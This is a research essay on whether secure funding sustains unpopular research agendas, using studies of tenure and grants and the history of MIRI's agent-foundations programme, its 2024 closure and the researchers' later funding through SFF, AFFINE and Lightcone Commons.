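The increase in novelty was small. Within the same subfield, a professor's papers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to be novel after tenure than before. Among papers in the same journal, the difference was 0.7 points. Novelty also rose gradually, without a jump at tenure, so the increase could partly reflect experience. The break in publication rates is easier to connect with tenure. It appeared at the same point relative to tenure whether people received it six or fourteen years after their doctorates, and the researchers found no such break among similar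 scientists in Europe or in US government laboratories.

Even so, Tripodi and colleagues describe their results as correlations. Every professor in the main sample had earned tenure, and universities don't grant it at random. Tenure also changes more than job security. *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023), a survey of US professors, found that administrative duties often jump after tenure and can explain much of the fall in research hours. Publication counts can't show whether a mathematician who publishes less is attempting harder problems, sitting on more committees, or working less.

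Tenured professors and HHMI investigators both moved towards more unusual work, but only the HHMI investigators produced more highly cited papers. Unlike HHMI funding, tenure brings no large research budget or demanding second review, which may explain the difference. The evidence is weak because the HHMI study compared investigators with other scientists, while the tenure study compared professors with their own earlier careers. Still, the contrast fits Manso's view that tolerance of early failure works best together with rewards for later success.

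### Block grants and longer grants

Block funding protects a research budget in the way that tenure protects a salary. Universities distribute it without making researchers compete for each project, which should spare them the pressure to resemble accepted work. Japan offers a useful test because its professors have had both block funds and competitive grants. Wang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published papers between 2001 and 2006, and analysed 1,399 responses from professors. They counted a project as competitively funded if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the institution, and measured a paper's novelty by how rarely the journals it cited are cited together.

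Contrary to the study's prediction, block-funded work was slightly less novel on average, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. Among assistant professors and women, however, block-funded projects were more novel. Researchers outside Japan's seven most prestigious national universities showed a similar pattern, but it was too weak to rule out chance.

Wang and colleagues then tried to work out whether competitions select different projects or winning a grant changes how researchers carry them out. They reasoned that if a project went as planned, the grant had not changed its course, so any difference in novelty must come from selection. By this test, competitions generally favoured novel projects. But they were less receptive to novel ideas from junior researchers, who also seemed to become more conventional after winning. The test is rough, and Wang and colleagues call some of its assumptions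 "perhaps heroic". Professors also choose which money to spend on which project, and may keep block funds for routine work.

The Japanese results suggest that security helps vulnerable researchers most. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a European study with a similar pattern. Early-career researchers who won grants from the European Research Council were more likely to do risky work than unsuccessful applicants were, but the study found no such effect among advanced researchers.

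In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a nationally representative sample of US professors how a hypothetical grant would change their research, and randomly varied its size and length. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they already had tenure, probably because an untenured professor with a seven-year grant may still face a tenure decision in three years.

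Myers and Tham assigned the grants at random, so better scientists were no more likely to get longer ones, as they might be in a real competition. But the grants were hypothetical, so professors could only predict what they would do. Changing a grant by a realistic 15–30% altered the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Professors also did not value extra time very highly. The average professor would give up about $50,000 for one more year, when a typical grant was $300,000 over three years. Myers and Tham conclude that grant design affects who applies more than how winners behave.

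The evidence supports a modest version of the argument. Security often goes with somewhat more unusual work, but the effect varies by recipient. Large gains appear only in the HHMI study, where researchers received much else besides security.

### From professors to small institutes

None of these studies looked at anything like a donor-funded institute with one unpopular agenda. In Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025), Tripodi says the tenure results may apply "to some extent" to other organisations that want to balance output and risk. But *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), a study of interruptions in NIH funding, says it remains unclear how far the theory of tolerating failure applies even within science.

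HHMI chooses scientists who have already made major discoveries, and universities grant tenure after years of scrutiny, but a small institute is more likely to choose people who believe in its agenda. They may be just as able, but fewer outsiders have tested their ideas. If most of the field is right that such agendas are unpromising, patient funding also costs more for each good agenda it finds. In the example above, if only one agenda in twenty were good instead of one in four, each good agenda that the funder discovers in the first year would cost 40 years of funding instead of eight.

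The studies also measure success by citations, which largely reflect what other researchers find useful, so a heterodox agenda could be on the right track and still attract few citations. Novelty scores can also mislead, because a respectable paper may cite an unusual mix of journals, while a paper on an unpopular approach may cite the same few sources as the last one. The findings are therefore better evidence about mildly adventurous professors than about researchers whose colleagues think their work is a waste of time.

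Job security also differs. A professor who loses a grant usually keeps a salary, at least for a while, but an institute's reserves don't give its staff that protection. If Myers and Tham are right that long grants encourage risk only in people with secure jobs, a long grant to such an institute should do little to make its existing researchers bolder.

Secure funding could still help by attracting people who already want to do unusual work and by keeping a team together. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* describes a technician who had to look for work while a laboratory waited for its funding, and who had left by the time the money came. Such a loss could badly hurt a small theory group, because few people elsewhere have the training to replace someone who leaves.

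Finally, HHMI investigators and tenured professors used their security largely to start new work, and professors' post-tenure papers on new topics were cited more than those that continued their old ones. An institute built around a single agenda uses its security to continue that agenda. A professor who gives up on an idea keeps the same job and has other topics to work on. The institute's researchers may have no other topic and may lose their jobs, and its leaders may have to explain to donors why the agenda they paid for is over. Stopping is therefore harder for them, and the same secure money may keep an agenda going longer at an institute than at a university, whether or not the agenda is any good.

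## Whether money kept agent foundations going at MIRI

Secure funding neither started agent foundations at MIRI nor saved it. It may have prolonged the work in between, because from 2017 MIRI could afford to pay for research that its leaders no longer considered its best hope. The programme followed the money only loosely:

| Date | MIRI's research | MIRI's funding at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Mathematics becomes the main programme | Nearly all income raised anew each year |
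| Spring 2017 | The 2017 research directions begin | About 18 months of reserves and no large multi-year grant |
| Late 2017 to 2019 | The 2017 directions become the largest programme, and agent foundations continues beside them | Multi-year grants from Open Philanthropy |
| December 2020 | MIRI reports that the 2017 directions have "largely failed" | A two-year grant and more than a year of reserves |
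| 2021 to 2022 | Agent foundations continues on a smaller scale | The largest gifts in MIRI's history |
| June 2024 | The agent-foundations team closes | About two years of reserves |

### A cheap start

Until 2012 MIRI also taught rationality courses and ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. It handed both over to other organisations, and early in 2013, after three months of planning, it decided to concentrate on mathematics. MIRI (2013) explained that good research on strategy or philosophy was hard to buy, because so few people could do it. It also expected mathematics to catch on more easily among academics, since a mathematician can enjoy a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, had commented on one draft within hours after it appeared on MIRI's blog. So MIRI took up agent foundations hoping that outsiders would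 join in, not because secure money had freed it from caring what they thought.

The start didn't cost much either. MIRI called itself "somewhat funding limited" in hiring researchers and was not sure it would hire any. It planned a series of small workshops, at about $5,000 each, to learn cheaply how to do this kind of research. The first, in November 2012, had four participants. It led to a way of using probabilities to partly get around Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own statements. Ten workshops would have cost $50,000, or about 7% of MIRI's spending in 2013.

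After that, growth depended on each year's donors. In summer 2013 MIRI asked for $200,000 for its research programme, which several major donors had promised to match. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI reported that it was more confident of its course and intended to put still more into technical research. By summer 2015 it had three researchers, with two more about to start. MIRI (2015) told donors that $250,000 would let it hire one to three more and keep twelve months of runway. Soares (2015) reported in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* that 263 donors gave $631,957, more than in any earlier MIRI fundraiser. Late in 2016 MIRI was still "fairly funding-constrained".

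Money determined how many researchers MIRI could employ in these years, but donors could have stopped giving at any time. *Logical Induction* appeared under those conditions. The favourable review of that paper then helped bring in Open Philanthropy's three-year grant, so here a research result led to secure funding.

### Two programmes instead of one

In spring 2017, months before that grant, MIRI's senior staff concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most intellectual work, might arrive sooner than they had thought. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) announced some exploratory research that MIRI would keep private at first, which became the 2017 research directions. Benya Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of this research around 2015, so the idea also predated the grant.

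Soares also forecast how much MIRI's public research would progress that year in each area, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). He expected a 2 for the area that included logical uncertainty, which had scored 5 in both 2015 and 2016. He expected a 1 for the problem of trusting a smarter successor, down from 4, and an unchanged 3 for decision theory. The forecasts reflected both how hard he thought further progress would be and how many hours MIRI planned to spend on each area.

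MIRI kept agent foundations running alongside its new programme, although its leaders were more excited about the new one. It could have dropped agent foundations at this point, and agendas at a small institute are easily lost. According to the wiki page *Agent foundations*, MIRI cancelled its 2016 agenda on machine learning when Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire left. In its 2017 fundraiser, MIRI said it had wanted since 2015 to explore several programmes at once when it could afford a larger team, and that it would now do so while continuing with agent foundations. A year later, Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that MIRI's financial success allowed it to take new directions "in addition to the old".

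This is the best evidence that money sustained agent foundations, but it is MIRI's own account, and Soares didn't say what MIRI would have cut if it had stayed poor.

Most of the new money went to the new programme. MIRI set out to hire about ten researchers in two years, mainly software engineers. It told donors that by December 2019 it had a net gain of eight, and that a ninth, due in February, would bring its research team to 20. Soares explained that engineers came first because good ones could speed up the 2017 directions, whereas the only people MIRI knew how to use on its earlier research were mathematicians of a "relatively atypical" kind. MIRI therefore couldn't expand agent foundations simply by spending more. It did find a few suitable people. *2017 in review* (2018) lists Sam Eisenstat and Abram Demski among the year's hires, though Eisenstat had joined by the spring, before the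 big grant.

The new programme also drew away Soares and Fallenstein, the founders of the old one, because it grew out of their ideas and Yudkowsky's. Scott Garrabrant and Demski became the main public authors on agent foundations. MIRI described some of its public results from 2018 as "relatively small" compared with two papers it was still preparing. One of those papers was by Soares, who had stumbled on a solution to the original version of an agent-foundations problem while working mostly on the new directions, so he still contributed to agent foundations after the move.

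### Giving up on the 2017 research directions

With its 2017 research directions, MIRI was looking for a new way to build AI that people could understand from the start. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, making many small adjustments that each reduce the network's errors, and the resulting networks are hard to understand. In 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". At the end of 2019 he was disappointed with the results but still sensed steady progress.

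In a December 2020 MIRI update, he wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep making it their main work. He couldn't tell whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They lost hope partly because they thought AGI might arrive before the research was ready.

MIRI had plenty of money when it made this decision. Open Philanthropy had awarded its largest grant to MIRI only ten months earlier. Secure funding had let MIRI build a big team quickly, but it did not keep the team's agenda going. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to new experiments.

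In the same update, MIRI chose two agent-foundations results, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, as its most interesting public work of the year, so this admission shouldn't be read as a verdict on agent foundations. MIRI also considered becoming a home for several different approaches to alignment, which would have suited agent foundations well, and the 2021 gifts would have paid for it. But its leaders spent the next two years looking for more promising plans, and MIRI later said that agent foundations received "smaller-scale support" in that period.

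### Why MIRI closed the team

MIRI's staff came to believe that little time was left before AGI. In 2017 they had collectively put a medium-to-high probability on AGI not existing by 2035. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was that it would arrive in nine years, around 2032. That year's language models impressed some of them more than they had expected. Politicians and the public were also more receptive to warnings about extinction than MIRI had assumed. MIRI therefore decided to prioritize policy and communications over research.

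MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the agent-foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and backed the team, had become "increasingly pessimistic" that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI praised the team's research and reported no flaw in it, objecting only that the work was too slow for the time left.

MIRI considered two ways to keep the team, one of which was to change what the team worked on. The newsletter doesn't describe the new focus, but earlier that year a MIRI staff member who disagreed with the new strategy had proposed one possibility. This person thought research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run, and wanted to use its experience with agent foundations to develop theory that could support safety standards and regulation.

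The other option was to make the team an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established charity receives donations for a group that has no charity of its own. The funds would have been restricted, so MIRI could not have spent them on anything else. AI Impacts, the forecasting project, had a similar arrangement.

MIRI turned down both and said only that parting ways "made the most sense". In a comment under the newsletter, Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that the leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to want to keep supporting it themselves, though he thought it was good that the work existed. This explains why MIRI stopped paying for the team but doesn't really explain why it refused to sponsor it, since other people would have paid.

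Some outside commenters thought the researchers might be better off separating from MIRI completely. One said they could then approach funders who disliked MIRI's politics. Another at first considered the closure a serious mistake and drafted an open letter against it. After talking to the team, this commenter concluded that the researchers would be better off controlling their own budget than staying in an organisation that had no hope for their work. Either consideration could have influenced MIRI, but MIRI did not confirm that either did.

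A third commenter thought the closure contradicted MIRI's new strategy. MIRI now wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than people, and a halt would give slow theoretical research more time. Soares and Yudkowsky could answer that they believe people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would use the time to enhance human cognition first and leave the problem to the smarter people who result. The commenter had anticipated this argument and wrote that those people would presumably want as much earlier work as possible to build on.

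That reply is persuasive if agent foundations is on the right track and its results will remain useful. To reject it, Soares and Yudkowsky would need to believe either that their enhanced successors could redo the work quickly or that a halt is too unlikely to plan for, and the newsletter doesn't say which they believe.

Money may have played a small part in the closure, but MIRI closed the team mainly because its leaders preferred to spend the money, and their attention, on something else. Earlier in 2024 MIRI expected its reserves to fall below its two-year target by December, and it was hiring staff for communications and governance. It could still have afforded to keep the team. At an illustrative cost of $1 million a year, keeping the team in 2025 would have cut MIRI's runway at the end of 2024 from about 2.1 years to 1.9. Under fiscal sponsorship, the team's donors would have covered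 that cost.

### Whose security it was

General support gives security to the people who decide how to spend it, who at MIRI were a few leaders. Agent foundations lasted as long as they were willing to fund it. MIRI regards this freedom to change course as a strength. It wrote in its early 2024 strategy update that it did not want to build particular beliefs or strategies into its identity, and that it should "just ditch" any that turned out to be wrong.

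MIRI gave up two programmes in less than four years, though it could have paid for either of them to continue. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry that secure money makes an institute unable to stop, but weaker evidence that MIRI stopped at the right time. The agent-foundations team stayed for more than three years after MIRI began to scale back its alignment research, and MIRI's statements don't show whether the leaders still had some hope for the team's work or had no financial reason to hurry.

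A gift earmarked for agent foundations, or one to a separate organisation run by the researchers, would have protected the work better. But either would have taken the decision away from MIRI's leaders, who may have had good reasons to stop, and would have protected the agenda whether or not those reasons were right. An earmarked gift also works only if an organisation agrees to host the work, and in 2024 MIRI declined to do so.

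### What the programme produced

MIRI's researchers and associates published five main pieces of work on agent foundations between 2016 and 2021:

- *Logical Induction* (2016) showed how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that it has not yet proved or disproved.
- *Embedded Agency* (2018), by Demski and Garrabrant, is a survey of open problems. It concerns agents that are part of the world they act in. Such an agent has no sharp boundary, is smaller than the world it has to model, must reason about itself, and may contain parts that work against each other.
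- Cartesian frames (2020) are Garrabrant's way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary. A frame is a table with a row for each thing the agent could do, a column for each way the rest of the world could be, and the outcome in each cell. The same situation gives different tables depending on what one counts as the agent, and the theory studies how those tables relate.
- Infra-Bayesianism (2020), by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of reasoning for cases in which none of the reasoner's hypotheses may be exactly true. The reasoner considers sets of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the action whose worst expected result within the set is best.
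- Finite factored sets (2021), also by Garrabrant, are a method for working out which of several variables came first from the pattern of which ones are independent.

An example illustrates the last of these. Suppose a sender transmits ones and zeros over a noisy line. 80% of the digits sent are ones, and the line flips each digit with a probability of 10%. An observer has both the sender's and the receiver's lists but doesn't know which is which. In the sender's list, ones and zeros each have a 10% chance of differing from the corresponding digit in the other list. In the receiver's list, about 3% of the ones and 31% of the zeros differ. If the equal rates in the sender's list are not a coincidence, the observer can infer that the list with equal rates came first.

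Four of the five results appeared after MIRI's first large multi-year grant, and MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021) announced both finite factored sets and that year's record gifts. The programme was therefore still productive when its leaders' hopes for alignment research were fading. But the best-known result came when MIRI's funding was insecure, and counting the others reveals little about their quality. It is also less clear how much infra-Bayesianism depended on MIRI's money, since Kosoy was a research associate there and had her own programme.

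MIRI judged such results by whether they improved its understanding, not by their practical use. In 2018 Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction and were not supposed to. He valued it because it made MIRI "a little bit less in-the-dark" about how a reasoner could assign such probabilities. The later results may also count as progress by that standard, but more theorems will not persuade someone who doubts the standard.

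### What would have happened with less money

If MIRI had stayed as poor as it was in 2016, with about $2 million a year, it could still have employed a few mathematicians. But in 2017 its leaders would have had to choose between agent foundations and the research that excited them more, and some of the mathematicians might have lost their jobs. Without money for engineers, though, the 2017 directions might not have grown so large, and Soares and Fallenstein might have spent more of their time on agent foundations. MIRI's own account suggests that money helped agent foundations on balance, but it could have either helped or hurt in these years.

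The gifts of 2021 make a clearer case. Without the two largest, worth $20 million together, MIRI would have ended that year with $9.6 million. If its other income and its spending had stayed the same, and leaving aside gains and losses on its investments, its reserves at the end of 2023 would have been

$9.6m + ($1.9m − $5.3m) + ($1.9m − $6.9m) = $1.2 million,

or about two months of its spending in 2024. MIRI would not have let this happen. With less in the bank it would have asked donors for more or cut its costs. But it would then have had to raise money for a team in which its leaders had little hope, or else close the team sooner. The gifts probably gave agent foundations an extra year or two at MIRI.

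The money matters less if the researchers would have carried on anyway, and at least one of them meant to. A little over a month after losing his job, Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he expected mainly to continue with agent foundations, although he had not yet found funding. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to keep going.

He was determined, but without a salary he had less time for research. He had spent much of his working year in discussions about closing the team and then searching for jobs and grants. He hoped people who valued his research would pay for it directly, so he would not have to keep justifying it in grant applications.

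## Agent foundations after it lost its institute

MIRI closed its agent-foundations team in June 2024 because its leaders thought the work was too slow. The researchers lost their salaries but kept their skills and their interest in the problems, so what they did next gives some idea of how much the agenda needed secure institutional funding. Two and a half years later, the research continues, but no organisation has replaced the team.

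This test is imperfect because the researchers were well known after years of being paid by MIRI. Their later careers show whether an established agenda can outlive its institute, but not whether unknown researchers could have started one without it.

### Where the researchers went

When Abram Demski announced in August 2024 that he was looking for funding, he also set up a Patreon page where supporters could pay him monthly. He didn't expect it to become his main income. One reader promptly chose the most expensive option, $500 a month, and another urged him to add one at $10,000. He would have needed 20 supporters at $500 to make $120,000 a year.

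Demski planned to work mainly on "tiling agents", which is the question of when an agent that can modify itself will keep the properties that make it safe. This is hard because the agent must trust a successor at least as intelligent as itself, whose behaviour it can't predict in detail. Soares and Fallenstein had listed a version of this problem in 2014, so Demski stayed in the same field after losing his job.

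Sam Eisenstat had more success with funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) listed $103,000 for his research, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) listed $593,000, half of which was to go through MIRI. MIRI had refused to sponsor the team as an independent group but was apparently willing to receive money for one researcher's programme.

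Less is publicly known about how Scott Garrabrant has supported himself. Neither SFF list has an entry in his name or Demski's, though either could have received money through a group or from another funder. Garrabrant and Eisenstat both helped write *Factored space models* (2024), which builds on finite factored sets and deals with causes at different levels of detail. The temperature of a gas, for example, depends entirely on the motion of its molecules, and the usual causal diagrams handle such complete dependence badly. The paper appeared six months after the closure, so much of the work was probably done on MIRI's payroll.

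Vanessa Kosoy had the least to lose, since she already had her own programme and other funders. SFF recommended $140,000 in 2025 for her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL).

| SFF recommendation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat's research | $103,000 | $593,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, technical research | – | $165,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, algorithm design | – | $79,000 |
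| CORAL | – | $140,000 |
| Total | $103,000 | $977,000 |

SFF's total for these groups rose from about 0.5% of everything it recommended in 2024 to 2.8% in 2025. Most of that money came more than a year after the team closed, and it was small by the standards of mainstream safety research. Stan reported that Redwood Research, a nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That grant is about 37 times SFF's 2025 total for these groups.

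### A new theory of concepts

The clearest sign that the agenda survived is Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which concerns how a mind should divide what it knows into concepts. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) compares it to data compression. A compressed file takes up as little space as possible, but a reader must usually unpack all of it to find one fact. Condensation instead organises information so that a reader can answer any question by looking up as little as possible.

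Demski's illustration is an information desk where clerks answer questions from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must then fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to keep the pile small.

Suppose visitors ask about fluid mechanics, population dynamics or both. Each answer needs ten pages of its own and the same five pages on differential equations. Three ways of arranging the notebooks give these results:

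| Arrangement | Pages fetched for one question | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 25 | 25 |
| One complete notebook for each subject | 15 | 30 |
| One notebook for each subject, and a third for differential equations | 15 | 25 |

The third arrangement, which treats differential equations as a separate subject, is never worse than the others. The clerk cannot do better, because the answers to one question fill 15 pages and the answers to both fill 25. Eisenstat's theory replaces page counts with entropy, a measure of how much information something contains on average. The expected amount a clerk fetches is always at least the joint entropy of the answers, and a condensation that reaches this limit is "perfect".

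Eisenstat proved that any two approximately efficient condensations of the same material must contain approximately equivalent concepts. Two people who organised the notebooks well would both end up with something like the differential equations notebook, and could translate between their systems.

This matters for alignment because people would like to know what an AI system is thinking about. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists Eisenstat among the researchers on a closely related agenda, where the hope is to identify the concepts a system uses and then inspect them for signs of danger. It estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on it full time. If an AI and its designers both condensed their knowledge well, the theorem would give a reason to expect their concepts to match. But the theorem doesn't show that trained neural networks organise information this way,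 and perfect condensation is a best case that real data may not allow.

Demski developed the idea further in *Condensation and relevance*, which grew out of conversations with Eisenstat. *A summary of condensation*, by another writer, compares the idea with related work. The former colleagues were therefore still working on each other's ideas, and at least one outsider had studied them. Their research persisted, but we can infer little from this about how much more they might have done with steady salaries.

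### Attempts to replace the team

After the closure, a supporter spent several weeks looking for a charity to sponsor the researchers and advising them on how to form an organisation. The researchers hadn't agreed on a leader or an agenda. Some supporters hoped they would eventually become a more organised team, while others thought an umbrella group should let each person follow their own ideas. They disagreed partly about what MIRI had given the researchers. A sponsor can handle donations and paperwork, but it doesn't give researchers a reason to work on the same problem.

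The result was the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied to SFF on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. SFF recommended the two sums in the table, which total $244,000. The $165,000 for technical research would pay one researcher for about 20 months at an illustrative $100,000 a year, or fund a team costing $1 million a year for two months. One of the people involved called AFFINE's funding relatively small and expected researchers to keep applying separately.

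Conferences have replaced some of the contact that researchers had at MIRI. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a five-day meeting at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, with about 35 places. Iliad, which runs events on the mathematics of alignment, organised the meeting, the third in its series. The programme included decision theory, causality and logical induction.

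Iliad also planned a larger meeting in Berkeley for August 2026, with agent foundations as only one of several topics. According to *Announcing ILIADIII AENEID*, it would have 150–200 participants, free tickets and travel support for those who needed it. Such meetings can bring in new people and give researchers feedback on their work, but a week-long meeting doesn't pay anyone for the rest of the year.

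People are still taking up this kind of theory without secure funding. One former MIRI employee began full-time technical alignment research in January 2026, working with John Wentworth, the main proponent of natural abstractions. Later that year the researcher was independent and still waiting for SFF to decide on a grant.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

Researchers without an institute depend on funders who will pay individuals. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had done so since 2017, when few others made grants in AI safety. Anyone with an early-stage project could apply at any time without an introduction. The LTFF's managers decided to close the fund in 2026.

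They still had money and applicants, but other funders had set up large programmes, and the managers thought they could do more good with their time elsewhere. One manager also said that grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics could create legal work or harm the reputation of the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Many of the grants that most excited this manager were of that kind, but over time the manager began to consider only what the host could comfortably handle. A fund can thus become more cautious even if its staff are still interested in unusual ideas.

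A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will also take applications at any time and make small grants to individuals. It has a different manager and a new name, so that donors will judge it on its own record. The LTFF gave it about a quarter of the remaining money. The LTFF's managers were to direct the rest, mainly through the first round of a new platform called Lightcone Commons.

### How Lightcone Commons divides money

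Lightcone Commons uses a method from SFF to help several funders choose grants together without pooling their money. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million and later rounds to follow every three months.

Evaluators read applications, rank the projects they would fund, and give an amount for each. Funders can make their own list or defer to one or more evaluators. If two people want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to the money each is directing.

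Suppose one funder gives $200,000 and defers to Alice, while another gives $100,000 and defers to Bob. The two evaluators submit these lists:

| Evaluator | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice ($200,000) | Policy group, up to $90,000 | Testing laboratory, up to $200,000 |
| Bob ($100,000) | Policy group, up to $120,000 | Theory group, up to $80,000 |

The software divides the money as follows:

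1. Both evaluators want the policy group to have at least $90,000. Alice directs twice as much money as Bob, so her share is $60,000 and his is $30,000.
2. Only Bob wants to give the policy group another $30,000, so he pays for that alone. He has now spent $60,000.
3. Alice has $140,000 left, which goes to the testing laboratory.
4. Bob has $40,000 left, which goes to the theory group.

The theory group gets half of what Bob wanted for it, even though Alice didn't rank it. Her support for the policy group helped indirectly, because without it Bob would have spent his whole $100,000 on the policy group and had nothing left for theory.

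This suits heterodox agendas better than a system that averages reviewers' scores, because one enthusiast with a budget can fund a grant and no other participant can block it. The first evaluators included Yudkowsky and Soares, who had lost hope in agent foundations, but they could not stop someone else from funding it. In 2024, for example, all of Eisenstat's $103,000 from SFF came from one panel of three evaluators, while the main panel of six gave him nothing. A year later the main panel, which by then included Soares, recommended $251,000.

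Funding that depends on one enthusiast can end when that person leaves. If Bob's funder defers to Alice in the next round, the theory group gets nothing, whatever it has achieved.

*Lightcone Commons: what I funded and why* (2026) is one evaluator's account of the first round, whose grants had been decided by November 2026. Funders followed this evaluator's list in directing about $5 million, probably because it looked so different from the others. That is encouraging for unusual projects, but the evaluator favored policy and better public reasoning. Only 4% of the $5 million went to AI safety work, and the public part of the list contains no agent-foundations group. The evaluator also reported a personal connection or other conflict of interest for 30–40% of the money, and had told the funders about it. Such connections are hard to avoid in a small field, but they may favor researchers the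 evaluators know over equally good ones they don't.

### Many short grants or one long one

Short grants take up researchers' time, including that of applicants who are rejected. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, imagines a fellowship that pays one person's salary for a year and attracts 300 applicants, each of whom spends a day applying. Together they spend 300 working days, more than the fellowship funds. Lightcone Commons puts the average wait for a charitable grant at more than six months and notes that applicants often approach dozens of funders.

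The platform has an interest in making the old system look bad, but its own procedure should save time. An application has four required sections, can be updated, and remains valid for later rounds. Evaluators can also recommend people who haven't applied, and some may have a budget for immediate grants. If an evaluator gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 the project is awarded in the next round goes back into the evaluator's budget. An immediate grant can support a researcher through a gap of a few months.

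Even a painless application leaves the researcher unsure of next year's salary. Suppose a researcher has money for one year and needs four renewals to complete five years of work. With one funder who renews 60% of the time, the chance of getting all four is

0.6⁴ = 13%.

Now suppose there are three such funders, they decide independently, and any one of them could pay the whole salary. The chance that at least one says yes in a given year is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. The chance of four good years is

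0.936⁴ = 77%.

Several short grants can therefore come fairly close to one long grant, but only if the funders decide independently. If all three defer to the same evaluator, the chance falls back to 13%.

The funders of 2026 are not very independent of one another. Of the roughly $24 million on Habryka's provisional list for the first round, about $10 million was from Jaan Tallinn, on condition that others matched it, and about $5 million was from Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn also finances SFF, whose 2026 round was expected to distribute $20–40 million, according to Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*. A researcher whom Tallinn's advisers reject may therefore lose two chances at once. Different evaluators can still make different decisions about the same donor's money, so the number of willing evaluators matters as well as the number of donors.

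Short grants work best for someone like Demski, who can do much of his research alone and intended to continue anyway. They are a poor basis for a team, because a group leader with one year of funding can't promise a new mathematician a second year, and several people who apply separately may not all get funded in the same round. This is roughly what happened after MIRI's closure, when the individuals found ways to carry on but the team did not re-form.

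### Theory that AI could finish

The supporter who tried to find the researchers a new home had another reason for continuing the agenda. AI might soon speed up research a great deal while still under human control, and the field would then need good theoretical questions ready for AI systems to work on. MIRI's objection that the research was too slow would also matter less.

The mathematical part of this forecast has come true. Clark (2026) reported that a system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. The conjecture, open since 2008, concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. A small theory group can now hope to settle questions that would once have taken it years.

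But Aaronson and Ambainis had already stated exactly what needed proving. Much of the difficulty in agent foundations lies in finding the right statement. In 2024 Demski himself thought that progress in AI safety was held up by confusion about the relevant concepts, such as human values. If proofs take up a fraction *f* of the work and AI makes them instant, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

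1 ÷ (1 − *f*).

If the proofs took no time, the project would go five times as fast if proofs are 80% of the work, but only about 1.4 times as fast if they are 30%. That smaller speedup would hardly change MIRI's judgement.

An AI system could also check hundreds of candidate definitions against a list of desirable properties, as Garrabrant and colleagues did with theirs in *Logical Induction*, and throw out those with absurd consequences. The remaining definitions would be better mathematics, but even one with every property on the list might have no bearing on whether a real AI system is safe. Similarly, faster proofs could extend Eisenstat's condensation theorem to messier data, but someone would still have to look inside trained networks to see whether the networks' concepts fit it.

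It is also unclear how much the field must spend now to have theory ready later. Future AI systems will still be able to read the papers, but the papers may not record which approaches the researchers tried and abandoned, or why a promising definition felt wrong. Preserving that knowledge is a good reason to keep a few experienced people at work, which would cost less than $1 million a year, a small amount compared with most AI safety research. It is a much weaker reason to build another institute around the agenda before anyone has shown that its questions are the right ones.

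## What useful feedback is, and what outside reviewers told MIRI

Nobody can directly test whether agent foundations research would make a smarter-than-human AI safe, and if a real one failed, it might be too late to learn from the failure. The researchers therefore depend on indirect evidence, much of it from people outside their group. MIRI received an unusual amount of such evidence in 2016, when Open Philanthropy arranged a detailed review of its research. The reviewers were mostly unimpressed, but a year later Open Philanthropy more than doubled its yearly support.

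### Feedback and conformity pressure

Useful feedback is information from outside a research group about whether its agenda will work. Conformity pressure is a reward for resembling accepted work, regardless of the agenda's merit. Several of the 2016 reviews contained both. Soares (2016) quoted them at length and answered them in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*.

One outside academic gave clearly useful feedback by finding gaps in the proof of a paper's main theorem. One step applied an inequality to a random number, though the inequality holds only for a fixed one. Used that way, it could give a probability below 1 to something certain to happen. This objection would have been just as good whatever the academic thought of MIRI. The academic suspected that the proof could be fixed with considerable effort, and Jessica Taylor, a co-author, posted clarifications.

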